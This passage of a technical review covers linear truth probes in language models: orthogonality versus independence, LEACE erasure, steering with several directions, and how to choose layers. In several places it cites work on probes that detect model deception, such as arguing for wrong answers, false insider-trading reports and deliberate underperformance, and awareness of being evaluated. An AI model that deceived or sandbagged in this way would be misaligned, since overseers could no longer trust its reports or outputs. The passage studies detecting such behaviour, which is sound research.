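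### Right angles are not independence

The angle between two probes' weight vectors does not determine how the probes' scores are related, though papers often treat orthogonal probes as independent. Wang and colleagues write that orthogonality ensures "independent complementary features", and Ravfogel and colleagues call the separating planes found in successive rounds independent.

In the running example, the mean difference is (2, 2) and the within-class covariance is diag(1, 4). The second probe, (−1, 4), is orthogonal to the first and looks useful. The average true statement scores 6 points higher than the average false one, the spread within a class is √65 ≈ 8.06, and the AUROC is 0.70. Yet the covariance-weighted cosine between the two probes, which is the correlation of their scores among statements with the same label, is

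$$\frac{-4+16}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{65}} \approx 0.33.$$

If the classes are Gaussian, the second probe also adds no information about the label once the first probe's score is known. The first probe has a gap of 10 and a within-class variance of 20, and the covariance between the two probes' scores is 12. A 10-point rise in the first score therefore predicts a rise of 10 × 12/20 = 6 points in the second, which is the second probe's entire gap.

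Requiring w₁ᵀΣ_W w₂ = 0 instead of ⟨w₁, w₂⟩ = 0 removes the correlation. Under this condition, called covariance-orthogonality, the second probe has the direction (−1, 1) and its AUROC falls to 0.50. The same happens in any number of dimensions if the first probe is the Fisher discriminant. Σ_W w₁ then points along the mean difference, so a covariance-orthogonal probe is perpendicular to it and gives true and false statements the same average score.

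We should therefore expect an accurate second probe whenever w₁ and δ point in different directions, because projecting out w₁ leaves part of δ for the next probe to find. In some real models the two directions differ by 60 degrees or more. *Null It Out* needed 35 rounds to reduce a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%, and Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions carry gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) explains that removing a classifier's weight vector can leave the classes well separated, because an effective projection has to take the distribution of all the points into account. Projecting out δ instead of w₁ would make the two class averages equal in one round.

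Even if a covariance-orthogonal second probe beats chance, it may only be correcting the first probe's error. With a strong penalty, the first probe in the example has weights (13, 7) and an AUROC of 0.93. A second probe with weights (28, −13) is uncorrelated with it within each class and has an AUROC of 0.71, but combining the two only matches the best single probe's 0.94. Real classes are not exactly Gaussian, so a second probe can add information of its own, for example if true and false statements separate along a different direction when they are negated. An AUROC above 0.5 is not enough to show this, so the researcher has to check whether both scores together predict new labels better than one well-tuned probe.

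Zero correlation is weaker than independence. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) gives the example of activations spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. Scores along two orthogonal directions are uncorrelated, but their squares cannot sum to more than 1, so if one probe's score is close to 1, the other must be close to zero.

Whether two probes are orthogonal also depends on the coordinates. Dividing each coordinate of the example by its within-class standard deviation turns the weights (4, 1) and (−1, 4) into (4, 2) and (−1, 8), which have a cosine of 0.33 and are no longer orthogonal. Likewise, probes trained to be orthogonal on standardised activations will stop being orthogonal when one converts their weights back to the original coordinates. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) deliberately applies a transformation that makes correlated steering vectors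 orthogonal, such as those for "coordination" and "power", which have a correlation of 0.87. In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), concepts that can vary separately are expected to be orthogonal only under an appropriate inner product, which may not be the ordinary one.

Nearly orthogonal probe weights are weak evidence that a model represents two states independently. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for six states, such as awareness of being evaluated and perceived risk, without an orthogonality constraint. The average absolute cosine between the weight vectors was below 0.06 in all five models, which they took as confirmation of "structural independence". But random directions in a large residual stream are also nearly orthogonal, and the vectors came from each probe's best layer,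 which sometimes differed between probes. The mean differences for the six states also had much in common, with one component explaining 68% to 97% of their variance. The paper attributes this component to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified. The weights can still be nearly orthogonal because a probe's weights partly serve to cancel whatever doesn't help with its own task.

Independence can also mean that changing one feature does not change another. Wollschläger and colleagues found that orthogonality does not guarantee this for refusal directions. Later layers are nonlinear, so removing one direction can change how strongly the model represents another in those layers. The researchers therefore train directions so that intervening on one does not affect the others, a property they call representational independence.

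### Keeping clear of a nuisance direction

When the researcher already knows what might interfere with a truth probe, the probe only has to be orthogonal to one or a few other directions. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, wanted a model to write in a style such as Shakespeare's without becoming less truthful. They found that the mean differences for style and truth overlapped more in attention heads sensitive to both than in other heads. In the heads sensitive to both, they found the main directions in which stylised answers differed from ordinary ones. They then removed these directions from the differences between true and false answers, and extracted truth directions from what remained. This gives style priority, because anything the two share is treated as style.

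Removing a nuisance's mean difference can have a different effect from removing the weights of a probe for it. Suppose the average activation of long statements minus that of short statements is (1, 4), and the covariance among statements of similar length is diag(1, 4). The best length probe then has weights (1, 1). A truth probe with weights (1, −1) is orthogonal to the length probe, but it scores long statements 3 points lower on average. A truth probe with weights (4, −1) is orthogonal to the mean difference, so it gives long and short statements the same average score.

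For detection, the truth probe's weights should be orthogonal to the nuisance feature's mean difference. For steering, the truth direction added to an activation must instead be orthogonal to a length probe's weights, or it will change that probe's score.

### Combining the probes into one direction

Truth Forest adds a single vector to each selected head, so it has to combine the three probes in a group. Chen and colleagues rank the heads by the accuracy of the first probe alone and then add up the directions with rapidly falling weights:

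$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{3} e^{-k}\, v_k.$$

Relative to the first direction, the second has a weight of 0.37 and the third 0.14. If the three are unit vectors at exact right angles, the angle θ between the combined direction and the first probe satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \sqrt{e^{-2} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.39,$$

which makes θ about 21 degrees. With two probes it would be 20.2 degrees, and with any number of further probes it would never exceed 21.6. The combined direction therefore stays close to the first probe however many probes the researcher trains.

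A turn of 21 degrees can still matter if it brings the direction closer to the mean difference. In the running example, scaling (4, 1) and (−1, 4) to length 1 and adding them with these weights gives a direction 11 degrees from the mean difference, compared with 31 degrees for the first probe alone. The AUROC drops from 0.94 to 0.92. Extra probes are likely to shift the direction towards the mean difference in real models too, because every probe that scores true statements higher on average has a positive inner product with δ. Since Sadeghi and Becker found that steering works better nearer the mean difference, extra orthogonal probes could improve steering even if the model has only one truth direction. Steering with a direct mixture of the first probe and the mean difference, at the same angle and strength, would test this explanation.

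## What extra orthogonal probes add in experiments

A second orthogonal probe that classifies better than chance may have found a second truth feature, or it may be detecting the first one along a different direction. Most published experiments are consistent with both explanations, because few check whether two probes together predict the label better than one.

The case for several truth directions starts with Li and colleagues, who probed attention heads in LLaMA-7B. At head 18 of layer 14, an ordinary probe classified 83.3% of the validation answers correctly. They trained a second probe on the same data, orthogonal to the first, mainly to get a second axis for a plot. It did better than chance, though they don't say by how much, and they concluded that truth lies "not only in a single direction but in a subspace".

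This is weak evidence, since a second probe can find what an imperfect first probe missed even when there is only one feature. Another of their results suggests that different parts of the model largely repeat the same information. When they trained a single probe on the combined outputs of all 1,024 heads, accuracy rose only to 84.4%. Overfitting may have hidden some of the benefit, because the combined vector had 131,072 numbers and the training set had about 4,700 answers.

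### Twenty probes in a row

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran a much longer version of this experiment using CCS, which needs no truth labels. Each run trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The main model was UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model specially trained to answer questions, and the other was GPT-J, an ordinary next-word predictor. Roger used only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds.

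On UnifiedQA, with all the datasets combined, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second was 91% accurate, and accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. Without the orthogonality constraint, CCS returned roughly the same direction from different seeds, at least on datasets where it was accurate. Roger concluded that the model has many truth-like features and that it might be hard to work out which one corresponds to its beliefs.

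Roger then projected out the mean difference between true and false statements instead of a probe's direction. After this single projection, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

Some of the 20 probes' accuracy can be reached without training. Roger's random, untrained directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. CCS evaluations reverse the predictions of any probe that scores below 50%, which helps random directions, but on a large test set this would add very little to the accuracy of a probe that was guessing. True and false activations must therefore be far enough apart in these datasets that many directions separate them.

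Collin Burns, who developed CCS, replied in the comments on Roger's post that the important question is how many of the directions are functionally different. If all 20 sort the statements into roughly the same two groups, Burns would treat them as equivalent. Many different planes can separate two distant clusters in a high-dimensional space, and Burns thought this was the most likely explanation. Burns thought the mean-difference result suggested that the model has functionally only one truth-like feature.

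Measuring how often the probes agree would help to settle whether they are functionally equivalent. Two probes with 92% and 91% accuracy would agree on about 84% of statements if their errors were independent, and on nearly all statements if they were functionally equivalent. Roger did not report agreement rates.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found a similar pattern for deception. They had Qwen models, and versions of them trained for reasoning, argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. They trained a logistic regression probe on the final token of each argument, then repeatedly projected out the probe's direction and trained a new one. Accuracy fell to chance after about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model, but took nearly 100 rounds in two larger ones. They describe the removed directions as multiple deception directions. However, they did not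 try removing the mean difference, so the number of rounds may only reflect how slowly their procedure removes that difference.

### Why removing the mean difference works

*LEACE* (2023) proves a theorem that explains both of Roger's results. For any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as cross-entropy, some linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations.

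The first half follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. A probe's average loss on true statements is therefore at least the loss at their average score, and the same holds for false statements. If the two classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and a probe that gives every statement that score has an equal or lower average loss.

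Projecting out the mean difference δ makes the two averages equal in one step. Projecting out a probe's direction usually doesn't. If the probe is at an angle θ to δ, the remaining mean difference has length

$$\|\delta\|\sin\theta.$$

Sadeghi and Becker measured angles of 63 to 76 degrees, at which removing a probe's direction leaves 89% to 97% of the mean difference's length. If each new probe were at the same angle to what was left, between 10% and 55% would remain after 20 rounds. A long series of probes can therefore succeed even with a single truth feature, provided that each probe points well away from the mean difference. Roger's probes may have pointed away from it because they overfitted. Their loss on test data was sometimes worse than a constant guess would give.

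The theorem applies to the average activations in the data used for the projection. On new statements the averages will differ slightly, so a little signal can remain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that equal averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 for every linear score. For example, if three true statements score 1, 1 and −2 and three false ones all score 0, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.67. A probe that minimises cross-entropy on such data would set its weights to zero, which gives every statement the same score and an AUROC of 0.5.

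The LEACE method itself equalises the averages while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\langle w, h-\mu\rangle}{\langle w, \delta\rangle}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma_h^{-1}\delta,$$

where μ is the mean and Σ_h the covariance of all the activations. The vector w has the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. LEACE thus uses the best probe's weights to measure how much to remove, and then subtracts it along the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, w is proportional to (4, 1), δ is (2, 2) and μ is zero. The activation (2, 1) scores 9 out of the 10 points that separate the class averages, so LEACE subtracts 0.9 × (2, 2) and leaves (0.2, −0.8). Ordinary projection leaves (0.5, −0.5). Both methods erase the linear signal, but the average squared change is 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for ordinary projection.

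The theorem also weakens Burns's argument for a single feature. Two classes have only one mean difference, however many features contribute to it, so removing it always stops linear probes from working. Another commenter on Roger's post demonstrated this with artificial data in which two independent coordinates each predicted the label.

The table compares two toy models, each with 20 coordinates. In the first, the coordinates are nearly identical copies of one noisy signal. In the second, each coordinate has its own independent noise.

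| AUROC of | One signal, copied | 20 independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| Any one coordinate | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Two coordinates together | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All 20 together | 0.92 | above 0.99 |
| Any linear probe after removing δ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Twenty orthogonal probes that each read one coordinate would look equally successful in both models. Only combining their scores reveals the difference.

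### Steering with several directions

Chen and colleagues tested extra directions in Truth Forest by adding them to attention heads while LLaMA-7B answered TruthfulQA questions. Their main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The table combines results from their ablation and their comparison of single directions.

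| Intervention | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6 |
| One probe direction | 34.1 |
| Orthogonal directions | 36.7 |
| Mean difference | 42.1 |
| Random Peek | 49.7 |
| Random Peek and orthogonal directions | 50.2 |
| Random Peek and mean difference | 63.2 |

Orthogonal directions add 7.1 points over the unmodified model, but one ordinary probe direction already adds 4.5, so the extra probes add 2.6. With Random Peek, which cuts answers off at a random token, the extra probes add only 0.5 points. Chen and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.014 over four runs of the full method. If this is a fraction, it equals 1.4 percentage points, and the 0.5-point gain is well within the noise. But the column heading has a percent sign, so the unit is unclear.

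The mean difference with Random Peek beats the full orthogonal method by 13 points, but some of this advantage may come from stronger steering. It used a steering strength of 15 instead of 10 and changed the model's next-word predictions much more. It raised the share of truthful answers to 77.2%, compared with 55.0% for the orthogonal method, but only about 82% of its answers were informative, compared with 91%.

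Chen and colleagues also varied the number of directions, averaging scores over several steering strengths and numbers of heads. The score was 37.2 with one direction, 38.4 with two, 41.1 with three, 38.6 with four and 37.5 with six. The peak at three is hard to explain by the directions themselves, because the paper's weights fall so rapidly that going from three exactly orthogonal probes to six turns the combined direction by only about 3 degrees. But adding directions steadily increased the disturbance to the model's predictions, so the strength of the push may also have changed.

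Chen and colleagues also found that, among five probes on one head, pairs closer to right angles tended to overlap less in the true answers they identified. They take this as a sign that the probes complement each other. However, poor probes also overlap less. Suppose the first probe identifies 80% of the true answers. A second probe that does equally well with independent errors would share 67% of the true answers that either identifies, while one that guesses at random would share only 44%. Less overlap is useful only if the combined predictions improve. Chen and colleagues also found that fewer probes worked well as the constraint became stronger.

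SPACE provides even less evidence about the number of probes, because its ablation never removes the orthogonality loss without also removing the contrastive loss. Wang and colleagues also use the probes only to choose attention heads. They get the steering directions by clustering the activations in a later step, so the final scores are an indirect test of the probes.

### Truth cones

Yu and colleagues found their cones of orthogonal directions by giving chat models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asking whether each was correct. They trained each direction so that adding it to a false statement's activations made the model answer "Yes" and removing it from a true statement's activations made it answer "No". A third term in the loss kept the model's responses to ordinary instructions close to its original ones.

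For each cone, they drew 64 random mixtures of its orthogonal directions and measured how often an intervention changed the answer. The table gives the average percentages.

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
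| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the larger models, at least five orthogonal directions can reliably change the model's answers, and so can most mixtures of them. This is a stronger result than finding five accurate probes, because the interventions affect what the model does. But one direction already works almost perfectly in every model, so the extra ones can add little.

The directions may also have little to do with truth. A direction that makes the model more likely to say "Yes" would meet both training goals, since adding it favours "Yes" and removing it favours "No". The term that protects ordinary instructions might not prevent this, because few of those instructions call for a yes-or-no answer. Asking "Is this statement false?" would separate the two explanations, because the correct answer for a true statement is then "No", so a truth direction and a "Yes" direction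 should have opposite effects.

### How many dimensions does a detector need?

Studies of detection often count how many principal components a classifier needs. This is different from counting truth directions. If a linear probe gives weight a_j to component p_j, its score is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\langle p_j, h\rangle = \Big\langle \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_jp_j,\; h\Big\rangle.$$

However many components go in, the result is one weight vector and therefore one direction.

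In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), ordinary linear probes, which each use a single direction, reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on Gemma 3 models. The paper still rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because the leading principal component alone gave AUROCs of only 0.61 to 0.80 on the same models, while five or more components recovered the signal. This shows that the leading principal component is not the best direction, but it doesn't show that detection needs five directions.

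In the same paper, probes trained on one kind of deception often failed on another, which is a better reason to doubt that one direction is enough. Even so, more varied training data may be a better remedy than more probes. The probes also failed when the writing style changed, but including several styles in training raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared one direction, two directions and a full linear probe on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both directions come from the same calculation, and the first is the one along which the differences within pairs of true and false sentences are largest.

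| Data | One direction | Two directions | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.989 |
| 250 CounterFact pairs | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.841 |

The second direction added almost nothing on these datasets. It mattered only when Vicidomini included negated statements, which the direction learned from affirmative statements put in the wrong order.

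Vicidomini interprets the gap between the first and last columns as truth information that lies outside a single direction, but the full linear probe is also a single direction. The gap may instead arise because the full probe's training can correct for noise, which the largest-difference direction ignores. On CounterFact, the gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.150 across 14 small models. Vicidomini argues that the gap shrinks when a model knows more of the facts, and reports this pattern within each model family. But the link is inconsistent, since the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B knew slightly fewer facts than the base version (34% against 36%) and had a much smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098).

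Using fewer dimensions can even improve a probe's performance on unfamiliar data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained logistic regression on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds of deception. They reduced the residual stream at layer 15 to 100 principal components. They then added the component that most improved AUROC on the new task, one at a time, until none improved it by more than 0.001.

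On average, this procedure chose between 8 and 15 components, depending on the task. Compared with a probe on the full activations, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on reports about insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on deliberate underperformance. These figures are upper limits, because choosing the components required labelled examples from the new task. When a language model instead chose 19 components without those labels, using descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the AUROCs were 0.881 and 0.662. In both cases the final detector was still one linear probe, and restricting the dimensions helped by preventing it from using features specific to role-play.

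### Choosing the number of probes

An extra probe is worth keeping only if adding its score to the earlier probes' scores improves predictions on new statements. Its AUROC alone doesn't measure this. In the two-coordinate example, the second probe has an AUROC of 0.70 but adds nothing to the first.

The test needs three sets of statements, with no fact appearing in more than one:

1. Train the orthogonal probes in sequence on the first set, tuning the first probe's penalty carefully.
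2. On the second set, fit one logistic regression that uses the scores of the probes kept so far, and another that also uses the new probe's score.
3. Compare their cross-entropy and AUROC on the third set.
4. Keep the new probe if the improvement is larger than the sampling error, and stop if it isn't.

With 200 true and 200 false statements, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.016, so a gain of 0.001 is usually noise. The standard error of the difference between two detectors is often smaller, because both score the same statements. One can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the facts and recalculating the difference.

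Testing on separate statements is especially important for later probes, which have less truth signal left to find and can easily fit noise. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that linear regression probes without a penalty put much of their weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. It gives three warning signs that a direction is spurious: its covariance with the label is no larger than sampling error could produce, the relationship does not reappear in a separate sample, and changing the activation along the direction does not change the model's output as expected.

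A probe that passes the test improves the detector but may not represent a second truth feature. A weighted sum of two linear probes' scores is the score of a single linear probe. Roger argued in the discussion of his post that combining logistic regression probes should therefore not help, since training could have found the combined probe directly. Another commenter replied that averaging can still reduce errors on test data. If two scores beat one, the researcher should retrain a single probe with more data or a better regularization penalty and see whether the advantage disappears.

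The case for a second feature is stronger if the second score changes how the first should be read. For example, a high first score might indicate truth in affirmative statements but falsehood in negated ones. A single weighted sum of the scores can't express this reversal, so the researcher can add the product of the two scores to the logistic regression in step 2 and test whether it improves the predictions in step 3.

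## Comparing layers and choosing among them

The method trains new probes at every layer because the same direction can carry different information at different depths. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows this for probes that predict a model's preferences. Probes from layers 2–17 were close to orthogonal to those from layers 29–59, and an early probe predicted poorly on late activations. But from about layer 26 onwards, a probe from any layer worked well at any other layer in that range.

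A layer curve plots each probe's held-out AUROC against its layer. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes similar accuracy curves by their onset (the first layer to reach 60% accuracy), peak, and breadth (the share of layers that reach 60%).

A rising curve can mean that later layers add information or that they make existing information easier to recover with a linear probe. A falling curve shows only that a linear probe recovers the information less well, and the model may still contain it. Many curves also have a long flat top, so the exact position of the peak means little. For example, Sadeghi and Becker found that AUROC for truthfulness and sentiment varied by at most 0.04 among the layers they tested from three-eighths of the model's depth upwards.

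### Simple facts early, arithmetic later

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, compares truth probes at every layer on nine tasks. The table gives a shortened example of a true statement for each task and the depth at which probes began to work in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Example | Statements | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 1,594 | Early |
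| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 1,594 | Early |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 1,594 | Early to middle |
| Counting, 2 cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille | 2,000 | Early to middle |
| Counting, 5 cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 2,000 | Late |
| Counting, 6 cities | The same, but with separate counts for two countries | 2,000 | Late |
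| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 | Late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 | Late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 | Late |

The other three models were the instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes were logistic regressions trained on 70% of each dataset.

Probes for single facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but for sums with one operation the AUROC was still only about 0.65 at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues say this gap arises because the model can retrieve a fact directly but has to compute a sum before it can check the stated answer.

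The counting tasks support this explanation. With two cities, the model can just check both facts, and the probes did as well as on the two-fact sentences. With five cities, the AUROC peaked at about 0.8. Most of that drop had already appeared with three cities, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

The tasks also differ in how wrong their false statements are. A false sum is off by at most 10, while a false city sentence names the wrong country. A model might represent the error in 37 + 15 = 900 in early layers but the error in 37 + 15 = 55 only in later ones. Repeating the arithmetic tasks with larger errors would show how much of the delay comes from the small size of the errors.

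### Early probes that get negation backwards

A probe that is almost perfect at layer 4 may still not track truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements and tested them on the negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Middle-layer probes trained on the same plain statements ranked the negated ones correctly.

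The early probes likely detect whether the city and country belong together. Paris and France do, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already described this problem using two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both plain and negated statements. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones. They approximate each activation as

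$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and type, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Here t_G and t_P keep their lengths, which measure how strongly each separates the classes. Least squares gives both vectors. With balanced data, t_G is a quarter of the sum of the plain and negated mean differences, and t_P is a quarter of their difference.

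This formula predicts when a probe will get negation backwards. The mean difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for plain statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe with weights t_G + t_P therefore gives true and false negated statements average scores that differ by

$$2\langle t_G + t_P,\; t_G - t_P\rangle = 2\big(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\big).$$

If t_P is longer, the gap is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. If t_G is longer, the probe transfers correctly.

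Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction accounted for at each layer. This is Bürger and colleagues' term for the variance left after centring each dataset and averaging its true and false activations separately. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of this variance and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G was ahead and t_P's share was falling. This matches the formula, since the probes failed on negation where t_P was stronger and succeeded once t_G was.

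Marks and Tegmark found the same sequence in an older model, LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and the negated versions separate along the opposite direction. The two directions then become orthogonal, and in later layers they line up.

Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied in Llama-3-8B. They found two-dimensional truth subspaces there, as well as at layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B and layer 16 of Gemma-7B, and described the structure as universal. Poulis and colleagues argue that this structure is a stage of processing, which researchers can mistake for a fixed property of the model if they study only one layer.

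The general direction, t_G, is still useful. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from t_G and a direction that detects negation. On new topics it was 93.9% accurate, about the same as logistic regression trained on the same mixture of plain and negated statements (94.5%). On sentences joined with "and" or "or", which neither classifier had seen in training, it was 75.1% accurate and logistic regression was 70.2% accurate.

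An orthogonality constraint usually won't find t_P. In a balanced mixture of plain and negated statements, t_P cancels out of both class averages, so it only adds noise for a probe trained on truth labels. To find t_P, the researcher has to relabel the statements by whether the city and country match, ignoring "not", and train a separate probe on those labels. That probe's score indicates truth only when combined with a probe that detects negation.

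### How directions change with depth and context

For the first four tasks in the table, which involve simple facts, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from different early layers pointed in different directions, while those from later layers were much more alike. The change happened sharply in the middle of the model. The directions converged less for arithmetic and the harder counting tasks.

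Probes with different weights can still give nearly the same scores, so low cosine similarity between the weights of two layers' probes can make the layers look more different than they are. The study of preferences tested directly whether probes were interchangeable by applying each layer's probe to every other layer's activations.

Context can also rotate a truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with or without a relevant passage in the prompt. At every layer, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the one for the true response, then measured the angle between the difference vector with the passage and the one without it.

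The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, it began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest at layers 20 to 25. In later layers it mostly levelled off, but in three of the models it rose again when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

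These angles measure how the passage changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, whether or not the statement is true. Reversing a statement's label would flip both differences and leave the angle between them unchanged. The right angles in early layers may also reflect a lack of signal, since random directions would be nearly orthogonal too. Adarsh and colleagues' separate probes, which do depend on the labels, were usually inaccurate in early layers and often most accurate in middle ones.

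*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even context irrelevant to whether a sentence is true noticeably moved the sentence along probe directions.

Truth directions also depend on the instructions in the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three simplest factual tasks, the new directions were almost orthogonal to those from the bare statements, and probes trained on bare single facts did much worse on the new prompts at some layers. Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little, but dropping the word "Answer" brought the directions close to the originals again. A layer curve should therefore be measured with the same prompt as the finished detector will use.

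### Rules for choosing a layer

The most direct rule is to pick the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out statements. Bajwa and Poesio apply a version of this rule using only the training data, so the evaluation data doesn't affect the choice. They compute the cross-validated AUROC of the mean difference at all 32 layers, keeping both statements of a pair in the same fold, and take the earliest layer with the highest score.

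The layer this rule picks depends heavily on the validation statements. If they are all plain sentences about cities, an early layer where the probe gets negation backwards can score as well as a later layer where it doesn't. Von Klinski and colleagues had a similar problem with two lie-detection probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Their general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5, where the probes were weak or near chance on most evaluations. When they selected on role-play data instead, they got layers 22 and 36, where the probes did much better on some evaluations and worse on others.

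Another rule avoids training probes altogether. Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues choose the layer where the classes are furthest apart relative to their internal spread. Poulis and colleagues write this ratio as

$$R = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_{\text{false}} - \mu\|^2}{\text{Var}_{\text{true}} + \text{Var}_{\text{false}}},$$

where μ is the overall average and each term averages over all the coordinates. The rule is quick, but it counts variation that a probe could ignore. In the two-coordinate example, where the class averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the variances are 1 and 4, the ratio is 4/10 = 0.40. Adding two coordinates with variance 4 and no information about truth lowers it to 4/26 = 0.15, although the best probe still has an AUROC of 0.94.

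The ratio doesn't always identify a single best layer either. Bao and colleagues found a peak at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, but in Llama-2-7B they found one only for the Spanish translation statements. Poulis and colleagues found that the peak layer varied by task. On plain statements, the ratio also can't distinguish t_G from t_P, since both separate the class averages.

Testing on negated statements solves that problem. The researcher trains a probe at each layer on plain statements and keeps only the layers whose probes also rank negated statements correctly. The negated statements then count as validation data, so the final test needs different facts. A probe that passes this check can still fail, for example when the topic or writing style changes.

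High probe accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe detects, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes. Marks and Tegmark therefore chose their layer by causal effect, taking the last layer at which copying the end-of-sentence vector had a clear effect in their experiment with the Chicago and Toronto prompts. For LLaMA-2-13B, this was layer 15. This rule suits a direction meant for steering, but the best layer for detection may be different. Bajwa and Poesio choose the two layers separately.

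### How much the best layer's score is inflated

Picking the highest point on a curve also picks up luck. Suppose that the probes at all 32 layers are only guessing, and that each has an independent chance of being right on each of 200 test statements. One probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer's expected accuracy is

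$$0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.035 \approx 0.57.$$

With 100 true and 100 false statements, the same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.58. Choosing the best of 1,024 attention heads is riskier, because the best head's expected accuracy is about 61% even if every head performs at chance.

Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes, and choosing the best layer inflates accuracy less than it would if the probes' errors were independent. If the chance errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the best probe's expected excess over 50% is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of 32 probes that guess at random would have an expected accuracy of about 53%.

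The measured bias from reporting the best layer's accuracy is also small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the peak accuracy over 12 layers with the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data. The difference ranged from 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks, none of which was truth detection. The best layer is much less stable than the peak accuracy. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained safety probes on eight subsets of the data, and the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 27 to 45 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

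The bias is easy to avoid by choosing the layer on one split and reporting its score on another. Sadeghi and Becker used this method to check their fixed layer, which is at about 0.44 of each model's depth. Its AUROC was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and concept. For truthfulness in Qwen, the fixed layer scored 0.961 and the best layer scored 0.967.

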